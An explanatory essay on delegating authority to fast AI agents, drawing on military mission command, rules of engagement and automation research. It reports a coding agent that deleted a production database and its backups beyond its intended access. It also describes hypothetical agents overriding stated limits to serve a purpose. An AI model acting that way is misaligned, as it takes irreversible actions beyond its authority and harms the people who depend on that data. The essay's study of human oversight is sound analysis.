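# Which Decisions Should Stay Human When AI Agents Act at Machine Speed

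## Delegation, supervision and the problem of speed

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to take actions such as running code, moving money or sending messages. Its supervisor is the person who sets its task, can approve or stop its actions, and answers for the result. Definitions of an agent vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, identifies their common features as some independent planning, deciding and acting towards a goal that a user has set.

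An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in the time a person needs to judge one, so someone has to settle in advance which decisions the agent may make alone and which it must leave to a person. The line between them is the authority boundary. An agent that reaches it should escalate, or pass the decision to someone with more authority before acting. Armed forces and airlines dealt with versions of this problem decades before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

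### Who may decide and who answers for it

Military doctrine, the official written guidance on how a force operates, distinguishes between authority, responsibility and accountability, which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines authority as the right and power to judge, act or command, and responsibility as the expectation that a person will carry out a duty to an accepted standard. Accountability means accepting the outcome, and a commander is accountable "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault".

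Delegated authority is the right to decide and act in another's name, within stated limits. Under the Australian doctrine, a commander can delegate authority and even responsibility for particular tasks, but stays accountable for the mission and for the lives of subordinates. ADP 6-0, the US Army's 2019 doctrine on command, takes the same position. Under it, subordinates are accountable to their commander for how they use delegated authority, and the commander alone is accountable for the resulting actions.

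Most guidance on AI agents copies this arrangement. IMDA holds that the organisations deploying agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, goes further and counts the transfer of accountability as part of delegation. In the markets it describes, an agent that passes work to another agent stays liable for it by contract and puts up a financial stake before starting. That could work for debts, but it is harder to see how it would work for anything else, and some person or company still has to fund the stake.

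The same researchers warn about the "moral crumple zone", the position of a person who has no real control over an outcome and is kept in the process only to absorb the blame. Speed can put a supervisor in this position. Responsibility, on the Australian account, requires the power and ability to do what others expect. A supervisor who cannot react in time lacks that ability but is still held accountable.

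Authority also differs from access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research, defines delegated authority by which changes a system may initiate and whose authorisation it needs. Passwords and access tokens determine only what an agent can do. IMDA uses "authority" more loosely, to mean the actions an agent's tools and permissions allow.

### Consent, exception and the loop

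Under management by consent, the machine may act only after a person approves the action, while under management by exception it acts unless a person stops it in time. Both terms have been used in cockpit automation. The Airbus A320, when it was new, used management by consent for programmed descents from cruising height, which would not start until the pilot enabled them. Flight computers of that generation otherwise used management by exception, flying a whole programmed route unless the pilot intervened.

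Under management by consent, an agent that gets no answer must not act, but under management by exception it may go ahead. People manage each other both ways. US Army doctrine leans towards exception, with subordinates, as far as possible, reporting what they intend to do and then doing it unless the commander refuses permission.

Debates about weapons use another set of terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) says a weapon has a human "in the loop" if it selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it needs no human input. "In the loop" therefore corresponds to consent, and "on the loop" to exception.

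The match is only approximate, because people use "in the loop" for almost any human involvement. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) notes that US nuclear policy uses the phrase for actions critical to "informing" a presidential decision as well as to executing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to several traditions. In aviation the human was there to prevent unintended harm, in weapons policy to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. Someone who promises "a human in the loop" could mean any of these. The terms "consent" and "exception" at least specify who has to act first.

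Labels such as "on the loop" do not specify whether the person has enough time to intervene. Human Rights Watch classes some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it considers the human supervision too limited. Writing about software, Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

One agent can also work under several arrangements at once. IMDA's guidance describes a range in which a human approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or only observes and may audit the record later. The last arrangement is weaker than supervision by exception because an audit comes too late to stop an action.

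### An outage at night

Suppose an agent runs a company's online ordering service at night, and the on-call engineer needs five minutes to answer. *Being On-Call*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, gives five minutes as a typical response time for services that users depend on directly, and thirty minutes for less urgent ones. At three in the morning, storage fills up and orders stop going through. The agent can restart a server, switch to a backup and lose the latest orders, or delete data to free space.

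If every action needs consent, the agent pages the engineer and waits. The shop stays shut for at least five minutes, even if a restart would have fixed it in seconds. Five minutes is also only enough time to get an answer. For that answer to be of much use, the engineer must first build situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will come next.

A veto works only if a person has time to notice, understand and stop an action before it becomes impossible to undo. If every action goes ahead unless someone objects, an agent might send a message that it will delete data in one minute, and the minute could pass while the engineer is still looking for the phone. The engineer would then have a veto but no chance to use it.

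So whether an agent needs human approval should probably depend on the action. A needless restart does little harm, which makes waiting for permission hard to justify. The case for approval is stronger for deleting data, which may be gone for good. Switching to the backup is harder to decide, because switching is certain to lose some orders while waiting loses others, and the right choice depends on what each minute of outage costs.

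How much human control a task needs depends largely on whether it can be reversed. Tomašev and colleagues ask for stricter controls on irreversible tasks such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email. IMDA recommends human approval for the same kinds of action, and adds that systems should deny an action by default when supervisors are out of reach. US Army doctrine gives the opposite instruction for when a commander is out of reach. A subordinate with little time to seize an opportunity must then depart from orders, and when in doubt should act, provided the action fits the commander's intent (a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state). The disagreement seems to come from different concerns, missed opportunities for the Army and irreversible mistakes for IMDA.

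In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. An engineer who took five minutes to respond would have been too late to prevent the deletion.

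Requiring human consent might have helped, but the system had no step for it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. The hosting company's interface let one call erase a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, and broadly scoped tokens gave the agent much more access than anyone had meant to authorize, letting it reach from one environment into another.

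### Deadlines and volume

"Machine speed" covers two pressures that people often confuse. One is a deadline that leaves too little time for a single decision, and the other is a large number of decisions, which gradually reduces the attention each one gets.

The outage is a deadline problem, because the engineer faces the question too late, even if it is the only one that night. On a quiet night, the same agent under strict consent might ask permission for something routine once a minute, or 480 times in an eight-hour shift. None of these requests is urgent and the agent will wait for an answer, but by the three-hundredth the engineer may well be tapping "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the common term for this, approval fatigue, which means that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Automation bias, a related tendency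 to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can occur on the first request.

There is decent evidence that the volume of requests matters even without time pressure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests. The catch rate, meaning the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Permission requests in Claude Code wait for an answer, so a countdown is unlikely to explain the drop. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't track how any one person's catch rate changed. Anthropic was also making the case for an automated replacement for human approval.

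The company reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude puts forward. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless. But the difference between the two rates fits the idea that people look harder at a few large questions than at many small ones, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

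Pilots seem to treat the pressures as distinct. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for management by consent, mostly for the sake of control. High time pressure, high workload and tasks of low importance shifted their preferences towards management by exception. The survey recorded what pilots said they wanted, which may differ from what would have kept them safest. Users of coding agents also move towards management by exception as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of an Anthropic usage study from February 2026, reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

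That drift has a drawback. Under consent, a fast agent's requests pile up waiting for approval. Exception removes the queue, but anyone who wants to stop an action must do so before it finishes. A second engineer would halve the queue but could not stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, and an extra hour to answer would not help a reviewer who has stopped paying attention by request 300.

Adding human overseers has limits too. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively oversee, and ask how many agents a person can watch without excessive fatigue or error. They expect overseers to fall back on rules of thumb if requests come too often. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person approving an agent's steps is usually also using it to do their own work, and that agents produce material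 faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

Anthropic responded by moving the first review to software. Since August 2026, an automated check has screened actions by default in new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the engineer in the example faces much the same problem as before.

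### What the evidence can show

Military doctrine offers long experience in delegating to people who may be out of reach. Rules of engagement state when, where and on whose authority a force may use violence, so they are an example of written limits on who may make decisions that cannot be undone. Automation research offers measurements of how people perform when a machine takes over part of their job, and scales, including one with ten levels, for describing how much the machine has taken over.

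Zhu and Cai argue that the quality of a source as evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. A technical specification, for example, is the best authority on what a protocol requires but a poor guide to whether systems built on it work. The same caution applies to evidence about supervision.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and law | Where institutions draw the boundary, and who answers for a decision | Whether people keep to it when time is short |
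| Scales of automation | How a person and a machine divide a task | Which division suits a given decision |
| Decision rules and formal models | What follows from stated costs, delays and error rates | Whether those numbers hold in practice |
| Experiments | Whether changing one condition, such as workload, changes performance | Whether people act the same way with their own systems at stake |
| Usage records | What supervisors do in ordinary work, over many sessions | Whether a given approval was right |
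| Accident reports | That a failure can happen, and through which steps | How often it happens, and how often supervision prevented it |

Usage records need particularly careful interpretation because the users and their work change over time. In a February 2026 report on how long Claude Code runs between human inputs, Anthropic noted that the longest runs had shortened somewhat since mid-January. It suggested that this was because the number of users had doubled by mid-February and people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. Either change could shorten the runs even if no supervisor had become more watchful.

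## Mission command: delegating by stating the purpose

In mission command, a commander states an operation's purpose and intended result, and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The US Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) justifies this on the grounds that no one person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision in combat, and that no one could keep up with the number of decisions. A supervisor of fast AI agents has much the same two problems.

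### From Prussia to NATO

Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, and over the following decades its reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, cut orders down to the main objective and each unit's mission. He thought commanders gained little by constantly intervening, because they took on other people's work and ended up with more than they could do. The German army wrote this approach, called Auftragstaktik (roughly "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888.

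The US Army's field regulations of 1905 contained a similar rule. An order was to cover only what lay beyond the subordinate's own authority, and to avoid detailed instructions if the situation might change before the order arrived. An agent that waits five minutes for an engineer can be in much the same position as that subordinate, because delay matters only relative to how fast the situation changes.

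NATO made mission command its overarching command philosophy in 2022 (Sjøgren and Nilsson, 2025, *Multinational Mission Command*). The national versions differ somewhat. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the principles of NATO and five national forces, partly from other scholars' accounts. The US list has seven principles, and the Australian list adds verification to the same seven. The British list combines trust, understanding and commander's intent with unity of command and freedom of action. NATO lists trust and understanding but does not list intent as a separate principle.

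### The seven principles

Competence comes first in the US list. Commanders continually assess their subordinates and delegate more to those who do the job well. Mutual trust means that the commander believes the subordinate has good judgement, and the subordinate believes the commander will support them after an honest mistake.

Shared understanding means everyone has a common picture of the situation and the problem to solve, though they may still prefer different solutions. The commander's intent adds the purpose and the desired end state. Commanders write it personally, and the US Army thinks it should probably be no longer than a brief paragraph, since soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Mission orders then state the result each task should achieve and leave out the method.

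Disciplined initiative is the duty to follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation, and then to pursue the intent and report when possible. Risk acceptance means taking a risk deliberately, after estimating and, where possible, reducing it. The Army distinguishes this from gambling, in which a commander risks the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

### What the commander keeps

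A US commander cannot delegate their statement of intent, the mission statement, the planning guidance or the list of information that subordinates must report. Commanders also reserve other decisions for themselves. They set the acceptable level of risk, and the Army wants them to deal with as much risk as they can, including ethical risk, before it reaches their subordinates. Rules of engagement and weapons control orders further limit the use of force.

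How tightly to control the rest depends on the operation. An air assault needs precise timing while the aircraft are flying and landing, but timing matters less once the troops are on the ground. The Army's cautionary example is the German advance through the Ardennes in May 1940. Some commanders resented their assigned routes and let march discipline slip, and on the narrow roads any deviation affected the whole column. On the second morning General von Kleist blamed the trouble mainly on independent decisions by junior leaders, and threatened offenders with death if it got worse. Days later, at the river Meuse, the same army wanted its officers to improvise. AI agents that share a database or a budget could similarly get in each other's way, even if each one made sensible choices.

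Commanders can also anticipate the decisions they will face. In rehearsals under the US Army's *FM 6-0* (2014), a staff manual since replaced, the chief of staff works from a template of expected decisions and cues the commander as each one approaches. The rehearsal also defines the conditions for steps such as committing the reserve. The engineer in the outage example could likewise decide at six in the evening how many lost orders would justify switching to the backup. A person would still make the decision and would have hours to think about it.

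A "commander's critical information requirement" is something the commander needs to know in time to make an expected decision. It may concern the enemy and the surroundings, or the state of the commander's own force. Commanders publish these requirements in a plan or order and change them as the operation develops. They keep the list short so that staff can remember it and act on it. The US Army warns that commanders who demand complete information discourage initiative and, at worst, damage trust. A supervisor who makes an AI agent report everything may end up with reports that nobody reads.

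No list covers every surprise, so the Army also defines "exceptional information" as vital facts that would have been on the list if anyone had foreseen them. Subordinates must report these facts immediately, and should report when in doubt. Recognising them takes a good sense of what the commander would want to know, so the rule is hard to turn into a fixed software trigger.

Reporting is also different from asking permission. A subordinate who reports that a bridge is down can keep looking for another crossing. An instruction to an agent has to specify whether it should report and continue, which is closer to management by exception, or report and wait, which is management by consent.

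### Repeating the plan

A commander can check how subordinates have understood an order before anyone acts. Subordinates give a confirmation brief immediately after receiving the order. In Marine Corps University's teaching page *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a commander explains that this brief exposes gaps in the plan and differences between the commander's plan and theirs. Subordinates give a backbrief later, once they have had time to plan, to explain what they will do from the start of the mission to the end.

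Ulysses S. Grant did something similar in April 1864, during the American Civil War. He told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources, left the method to him, and asked to see his plan. In his reply six days later, Sherman said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant could see from this that Sherman understood how his campaign served the wider one.

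Backbriefs require few resources. According to the military handbook appendix *Backbriefs*, they expose fewer problems than a hands-on rehearsal, but many task forces rehearse in no other way. An AI agent's written plan is a kind of backbrief. People do seem to pay attention to these plans, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than single actions. But a language model may restate an order fluently and still act differently when the disk fills up, so the engineer would learn more by rehearsing the outage on a copy of the system.

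### An order for the night shift

The engineer's order to the agent might read:

> Customers should be able to place orders all night, and by 7 a.m. every order they have paid for should be on record. Restart servers as you see fit. If the shop has been shut for ten minutes and I have not answered, switch to the backup, provided this loses fewer than 20 orders. Never delete customer data. Page me if storage passes 90 per cent, payments start to fail, or anything else happens that I would want to know about. Before you start, tell me what you would do if storage filled up.

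This has most of the parts the doctrine calls for. It gives a purpose and an end state, sets limits, names an acceptable loss, settles one decision in advance, lists what to report and ends with a request for a backbrief. It could still be misread in many ways.

The first problem is that the end state requires every paid order to be on record by morning, yet the agent may lose up to 19 of them. A colleague would probably guess that someone can restore the missing orders from payment records. An agent might guess the same, or it might treat the end state as absolute and never switch to the backup.

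"Customer data" is vague too. If old logs and backup copies fill the disk, the agent could decide that neither is customer data and delete the last usable copy of the order history. If the engineer replies "looking now" after four minutes, the agent has to decide whether that counts as an answer and stops the timer. The limit of 20 could apply to each switch or to the whole night. A shop page that accepts orders without saving them would satisfy the first half of the first sentence for a while.

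Tomašev and colleagues write that such orders arise between people when a more experienced person assumes too much about what a less experienced one knows, and leaves things out. The less experienced person may then be reluctant to object. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to have a similar weakness, because models tend to please users and follow instructions, and so may carry out an ambiguous request that breaks no explicit rule. They want agents to recognise such requests and challenge them or ask a human. That question takes at least five minutes at three in the morning but almost no time at six in the evening, which is a good argument for the backbrief.

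The engineer could close each gap with another sentence, but the order would soon grow into the kind of detailed instructions Moltke wanted to get rid of. Withholding the permission to delete is a stronger safeguard than wording the ban more carefully, because it then matters much less how the agent interprets "customer data".

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues want armies to direct robots through orders of this kind. They argue against "meaningful human control", a widely used standard in debates about autonomous weapons. They define it as a human operator directly overseeing a system and being able to intervene in what it does. Definitions typically require a trained operator, enough time to understand and step in, a well-tested and predictable system, and a framework for accountability. Hepworth and colleagues instead propose "meaningful human command", in which the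 machine acts by itself within a human commander's intent. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed directives written in advance, like those patients write about future medical care.

They argue for the change partly because direct human control slows down a machine that an army bought for its fast decisions. Constant supervision also depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Finally, they argue that armies in practice assign responsibility through the chain of command, which a standard based on one operator's ability to intervene fits badly. Jamming is less relevant to an online shop, but supervision there can also fail if an engineer sleeps through an alert.

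To show that the idea is workable, they revise Bunker's assessment of which principles a machine can meet (Association of the United States Army, 2020).

| Can a machine meet this principle? | Bunker's assessment (2020) | Revised assessment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | Can meet it | Can meet it |
| Mission orders | Depends on context | Can meet it |
| Commander's intent | Depends on context | Can meet it |
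| Disciplined initiative | Depends on context | Can meet it within set bounds |
| Shared understanding | Depends on context | Can meet it in a functional sense |
| Mutual trust | Cannot meet it | Cannot meet it |

Much of the support for the revised column comes from a fictional story. A commander loads an unconscious soldier who needs surgery onto an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle one for speed and cover. The order puts concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander with a recommendation. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

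The story is a useful illustration, but it can't show that a real machine would do this well, because its writers decide whether the vehicle succeeds. It also contains the kind of misreading described above, since the order only requires the vehicle to notify the commander, but the story later treats 5 per cent as the limit of the vehicle's authority.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working properly, since the vehicle exceeded a threshold to serve the larger purpose. That seems reasonable when delay could kill the casualty and a detour probably won't. But if the disk were full and the engineer out of reach, an agent that reasoned the same way might conclude that keeping the shop open outweighed the ban on deleting data. So a supervisor would need to specify which limits the purpose can never override.

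The revised conclusion about shared understanding is also hard to accept, because the same researchers concede that studies of human-robot teams have measured only the humans' understanding. They write that the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

### Trust without a shared past

A more basic objection to commanding machines this way is that short orders work between people who already have a lot in common. The US Army says trust comes from shared training, hardship and personal example, and sees few shortcuts to it. It says shared understanding comes from common education and professional language, and warns that this understanding fades without upkeep. Grant could be brief with Sherman because they had already fought together.

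A human subordinate also has a rank and career to lose, unlike an AI agent. In 1940 Heinz Guderian, one of Kleist's corps commanders, repeatedly disobeyed or ignored instructions meant to reduce risk. He offered to resign in an argument over a short pause after the Meuse crossing, and was surprised when Kleist accepted.

Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot trust anyone back, but argue that a commander can develop "functional confidence" in a machine that performs reliably within set bounds. They say this may be enough, while humans remain accountable throughout. Army doctrine offers some support because it allows for units formed at short notice, where trust may rest only on a common approach to operations until something shows that trust to be misplaced.

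Mutual trust also requires commanders to encourage soldiers to act, because soldiers hold back if they expect punishment for honest mistakes. AI agents may not have this problem. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database acted on its own initiative.

Functional confidence in a machine, though, comes mostly from testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing and evaluation practices, identifies eight assumptions behind them, and concludes that agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that keeps a memory of past work changes from week to week even if nobody updates it, and its objectives may shift under operational pressure. Test results may therefore be a poor guide to what it does in the field.

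This is already a practical problem. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

Richard and colleagues think narrower claims are still possible if testing methods mature, such as how an agent performs on a bounded type of mission or how much its behaviour varies between runs. They also want evidence to have defined conditions under which it expires. This partly supports the reply, but it justifies much less confidence than people place in an experienced officer. After many successful trials, the engineer might reasonably rely on an agent to restart servers, but would have to check again once it had accumulated months of new memory.

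### The evidence behind the doctrine

The evidence for mission command comes mostly from campaign history. One of the US Army's examples is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered about 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby, and the most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure.

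The manual tells this story without counting the small groups that acted alone and failed. It credits the story to a 2016 article from the website We Are the Mighty. It also dates the battle of Jena to 1809 and calls the Franco-Prussian War the "Franco-Russian War". These errors suggest that the manual uses history to illustrate its doctrine rather than to test it, though they don't make the principles wrong.

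The Ardennes case is better evidence because it includes initiative that did harm. But the Army attributes the German victory partly to French weaknesses, so it is hard to tell how much the German style of command contributed.

There is evidence that armies do not always delegate as their manuals ask. In the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' chances to lead. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) points to technology as another cause, because commanders at higher levels make more of the decisions when they have better information. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* raises a similar worry about micromanagement. A supervisor who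 can watch everything an AI agent does in real time may also be tempted to micromanage it.

Sjøgren and Nilsson interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders and found that the alliance's commanders lack some of the means that, according to earlier research, help national forces practice mission command. Their advice includes training people to take prudent risks, using simple language, and making sure that people read and discuss the doctrine, which suggests that some don't. However, the interviews record what leaders think is happening and don't measure whether units that follow the doctrine perform better.

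Other research on doctrine and practice finds similar difficulties. Nilsson (2021), in *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, surveyed Swedish Army officers and calls the practice "far from straightforward". Nisser, in *De fantasilösas sista tillflykt*, compares Sweden, Norway and the United States, and argues that entrenched behaviour often outweighs written guidance. *The last refuge of the unimaginative*, a thesis based on fieldwork at a NATO headquarters and 33 interviews, treats doctrine as more than its written publications. If that is right, giving an agent the manuals supplies only part of what makes mission command work among officers.

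ELICIT, a computer game built for research on military command, isolates the effect of a group's structure far better than a battle can. Each player holds a few facts about a fictional terrorist plot, and the group must work out who will attack what, where and when. Researchers organise some groups as a hierarchy and let others share information freely without leaders, then compare their speed and accuracy. But the players are solving a puzzle, and nobody acts on a commander's intent or does anything irreversible, so even a clear win for the leaderless groups would be weak evidence for delegating authority.

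Codified experience can show that a problem is real and recurs, and that an institution considers a method good enough to keep. That gives the engineer good reason to borrow the parts of a mission order. The US, British, Australian, New Zealand and Canadian versions all build on the Prussian model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate discoveries would be. The history also doesn't show how often subordinates misjudged their commander's intent, so the engineer can't use it to decide whether 20 is the right number of orders to risk.

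## Rules of engagement and laws that reserve decisions to people

A commander's intent leaves the method to the subordinate, but rules of engagement limit that freedom. Governments usually keep these rules secret, so the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides an unclassified set that any country can use. For US forces, *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the Operational Law Handbook for military lawyers, explains the public parts of the standing rules that the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005.

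### Permissions, prohibitions and silence

The Sanremo handbook is mostly a menu of numbered rules. For example, rule 23 A prohibits warning shots, 23 C permits them as a way to make someone obey specified instructions, and 23 D permits them outright. The staff planning a mission choose the rules they need and fill in the blanks. Every set of rules must include one on certain subjects, such as self-defence and carrying weapons, even if that rule is a prohibition.

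Under the handbook, commanders must also assume that they have no authority to take an action that no rule covers, except in self-defence. The US standing rules are more permissive. Some weapons and tactics need approval from the President, the Secretary of Defense or a regional commander. Otherwise, according to the Operational Law Handbook, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, until someone restricts it.

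Anyone who sets limits for an AI agent has to choose between listing the actions it may take, which makes it stop when it meets something new, and listing the actions it may not take, which lets it carry on.

Commanders can tighten the rules they receive but cannot loosen them. A US commander who restricts rules that the Secretary of Defense approved must report this up the chain, presumably because too much caution can also ruin a mission. Under the Sanremo procedure, a commander who needs more authority sends a request that explains why and what will happen if it is denied. Each reply lists every rule in force, so commanders only need to keep the latest message.

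### Who may fire on a smuggler's ship

The handbook's worked example is a fictional naval operation that enforces UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. Rule 24 B permits "disabling fire", shots meant to stop a ship without sinking it. The operation's commander has retained this rule, so a captain at sea may not use it until the commander activates it, even though the captain has the guns and the rule is in the orders. The commander can activate it for a single case, or in advance for a period, an area or a whole mission.

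If a captain meets a suspected smuggler, the decisions fall to different people.

| Action | Rule | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Order the ship to change course | 55 H | The captain |
| Fire warning shots if it refuses | 23 C | The captain |
| Fire to disable it | 24 B | The commander of the operation |
| Board it without its crew's cooperation | 93 G | The commander of the whole multinational force |
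| Enter the waters of a neighbouring country, Bravo, to disrupt smuggling | 50 F | Nobody at present, because the force commander refused the request |
| Fire back if the ship attacks | 11 C | The captain, without asking |

The force commander refused rule 50 F because the UN Secretary-General was pursuing diplomacy. A captain chasing a smuggler towards Bravo might not know about those talks and could hardly judge what an incursion would do to them. The person higher up has information that the person on the spot lacks, which is a good reason to reserve the decision and has little to do with who has better judgement.

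The same reply grants rule 20 D, which permits deadly force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission. But its opening paragraph cites "20C", a rule already in effect. A human officer would probably notice the mistake, but software that took its permissions from that paragraph would miss the new authority.

Retaining a rule delays action, and in this example the usual harm from the delay is that a smuggler escapes. The engineer in the outage example could retain the decision to switch to the backup in the same way. On a night with risky maintenance, the engineer could authorize the agent in advance to make the switch between midnight and four without waking anyone.

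### Self-defence and hostile intent

Mission rules do not limit a US unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit, but the commander may limit how individual members defend themselves. Troops may act in self-defence against a hostile act, such as an attack, or against hostile intent, which the US rules define as "the threat of imminent use of force". Anyone at any level may judge whether force is imminent, using the facts known at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.

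US forces can also fight without making this judgement each time. If one of the few people with the authority to do so declares an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members for belonging to it, whatever they are doing, unless they are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. A declaration moves part of the decision from a soldier who has seconds to an official who may have days, although the soldier still has to recognise who belongs to the force. Software teams can do something similar by labelling a database as "live" in advance, so that an agent doesn't have to work out whether anyone needs it.

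Hostile intent is harder to establish because it depends on what another person is about to do. Cole and colleagues require both capability and intention. They list possible signs, such as aiming a weapon or coming within firing range, but warn that no checklist can determine intent. In 1988 the crew of the warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

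An AI agent has no life to protect, so it's not obvious what its equivalent of self-defence would be. The closest might be a few protective actions it may always take, such as pausing its own work or blocking a stolen password. The list should probably be short, because an exception that needs no approval can end up covering a great many cases. According to a US Army handbook on Afghanistan, "the vast majority" of civilian casualties there occurred when troops were acting in self-defence.

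### Settings for air defence

Air-defence crews often have too little time to ask for permission, so commanders give them one of three weapons control orders beforehand. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

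The main difference between "free" and "tight" is that the crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft under "free" but must leave it alone under "tight". A commander who expects a large attack and has no aircraft of their own in the area might choose "free", then return to "tight" when friendly aircraft are due back. The commander makes one decision about how to treat doubtful cases, and the crew can apply it in seconds.

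An engineer could give an agent similar settings. During a busy sale, the agent might take any action not on a banned list. On an ordinary night, it might take only actions on an approved list, and while colleagues move the database, it might do nothing without an instruction. Someone has to remember to change the setting back afterward. None of the three orders corrects a wrong identification, and misidentification was part of what went wrong when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

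### Buying time at checkpoints

Escalation of force means trying less harmful measures before deadly ones. Cole and colleagues write that one of its main purposes is to create time and space, in the hope that nobody will need to use deadly force. In one US version, soldiers shout, dazzle the person with a laser or spotlight, show a weapon, quickly reassess the threat and only then shoot. In *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which draws on about 50 interviews, an Iraq veteran describes how his checkpoint dealt with cars that failed to stop. Soldiers pointed a laser at the road in front of the car, then at the windscreen. If the car kept coming, they fired a warning shot to the side, then shot at the engine, and finally at the windscreen.

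The early steps also help soldiers judge a driver's intent. A driver who stops is probably harmless. The intent of one who keeps going is harder to judge, but the Sanremo handbook lists failure to respond as a possible sign of hostile intent. An Army lawyer told the clinic that soldiers might reason that such a driver has seen the warning shot, knows the rules, and is breaking them on purpose.

Each step in that reasoning can be wrong. The clinic's interviewees described drivers with faulty brakes, drivers whose radios drowned out the shots, and one who was rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. One officer said that nine times out of ten, people who came too close "just weren't paying attention".

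For eight weeks in early 2006, the US command in Iraq counted all such incidents, including those in which nobody fired. Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006) reports about ten a day. About 5 per cent ended in an Iraqi civilian's death and 11 per cent in an injury. A junior gunner usually made the decision.

A count over a longer period suggests a similar rate. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 13,963 incidents at checkpoints and around convoys in leaked US logs for 2004 to 2009. Truthout's *Iraq* reports that 681 civilians and 120 insurgents died in these incidents, or about one civilian death for every 20 incidents. Channel 4 (2010), which worked on the same logs, counts 834 deaths in total, so civilians and insurgents don't account for everyone who died.

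These numbers don't measure the gunners' accuracy, which also depends on how many cars soldiers correctly let through and how many bombers they failed to stop. Because most drivers were harmless, even a careful gunner would probably have killed more civilians than insurgents. Some of the shootings were justified. Shortly before the 2006 article, a gunner near Fallujah fired at a vehicle that turned out to be full of explosives.

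### Following the rule and being wrong

In *Dangerous feelings*, Gregory (2019) reviewed 154 declassified reports on soldiers shooting civilians. Army investigators concluded that the soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 cases and broken them in five. Another 16 reports had missing or redacted findings. In one incident, soldiers shot a man because they mistook the potato in his hand for a grenade. In another, soldiers killed a three-year-old boy in a taxi that was going unusually fast.

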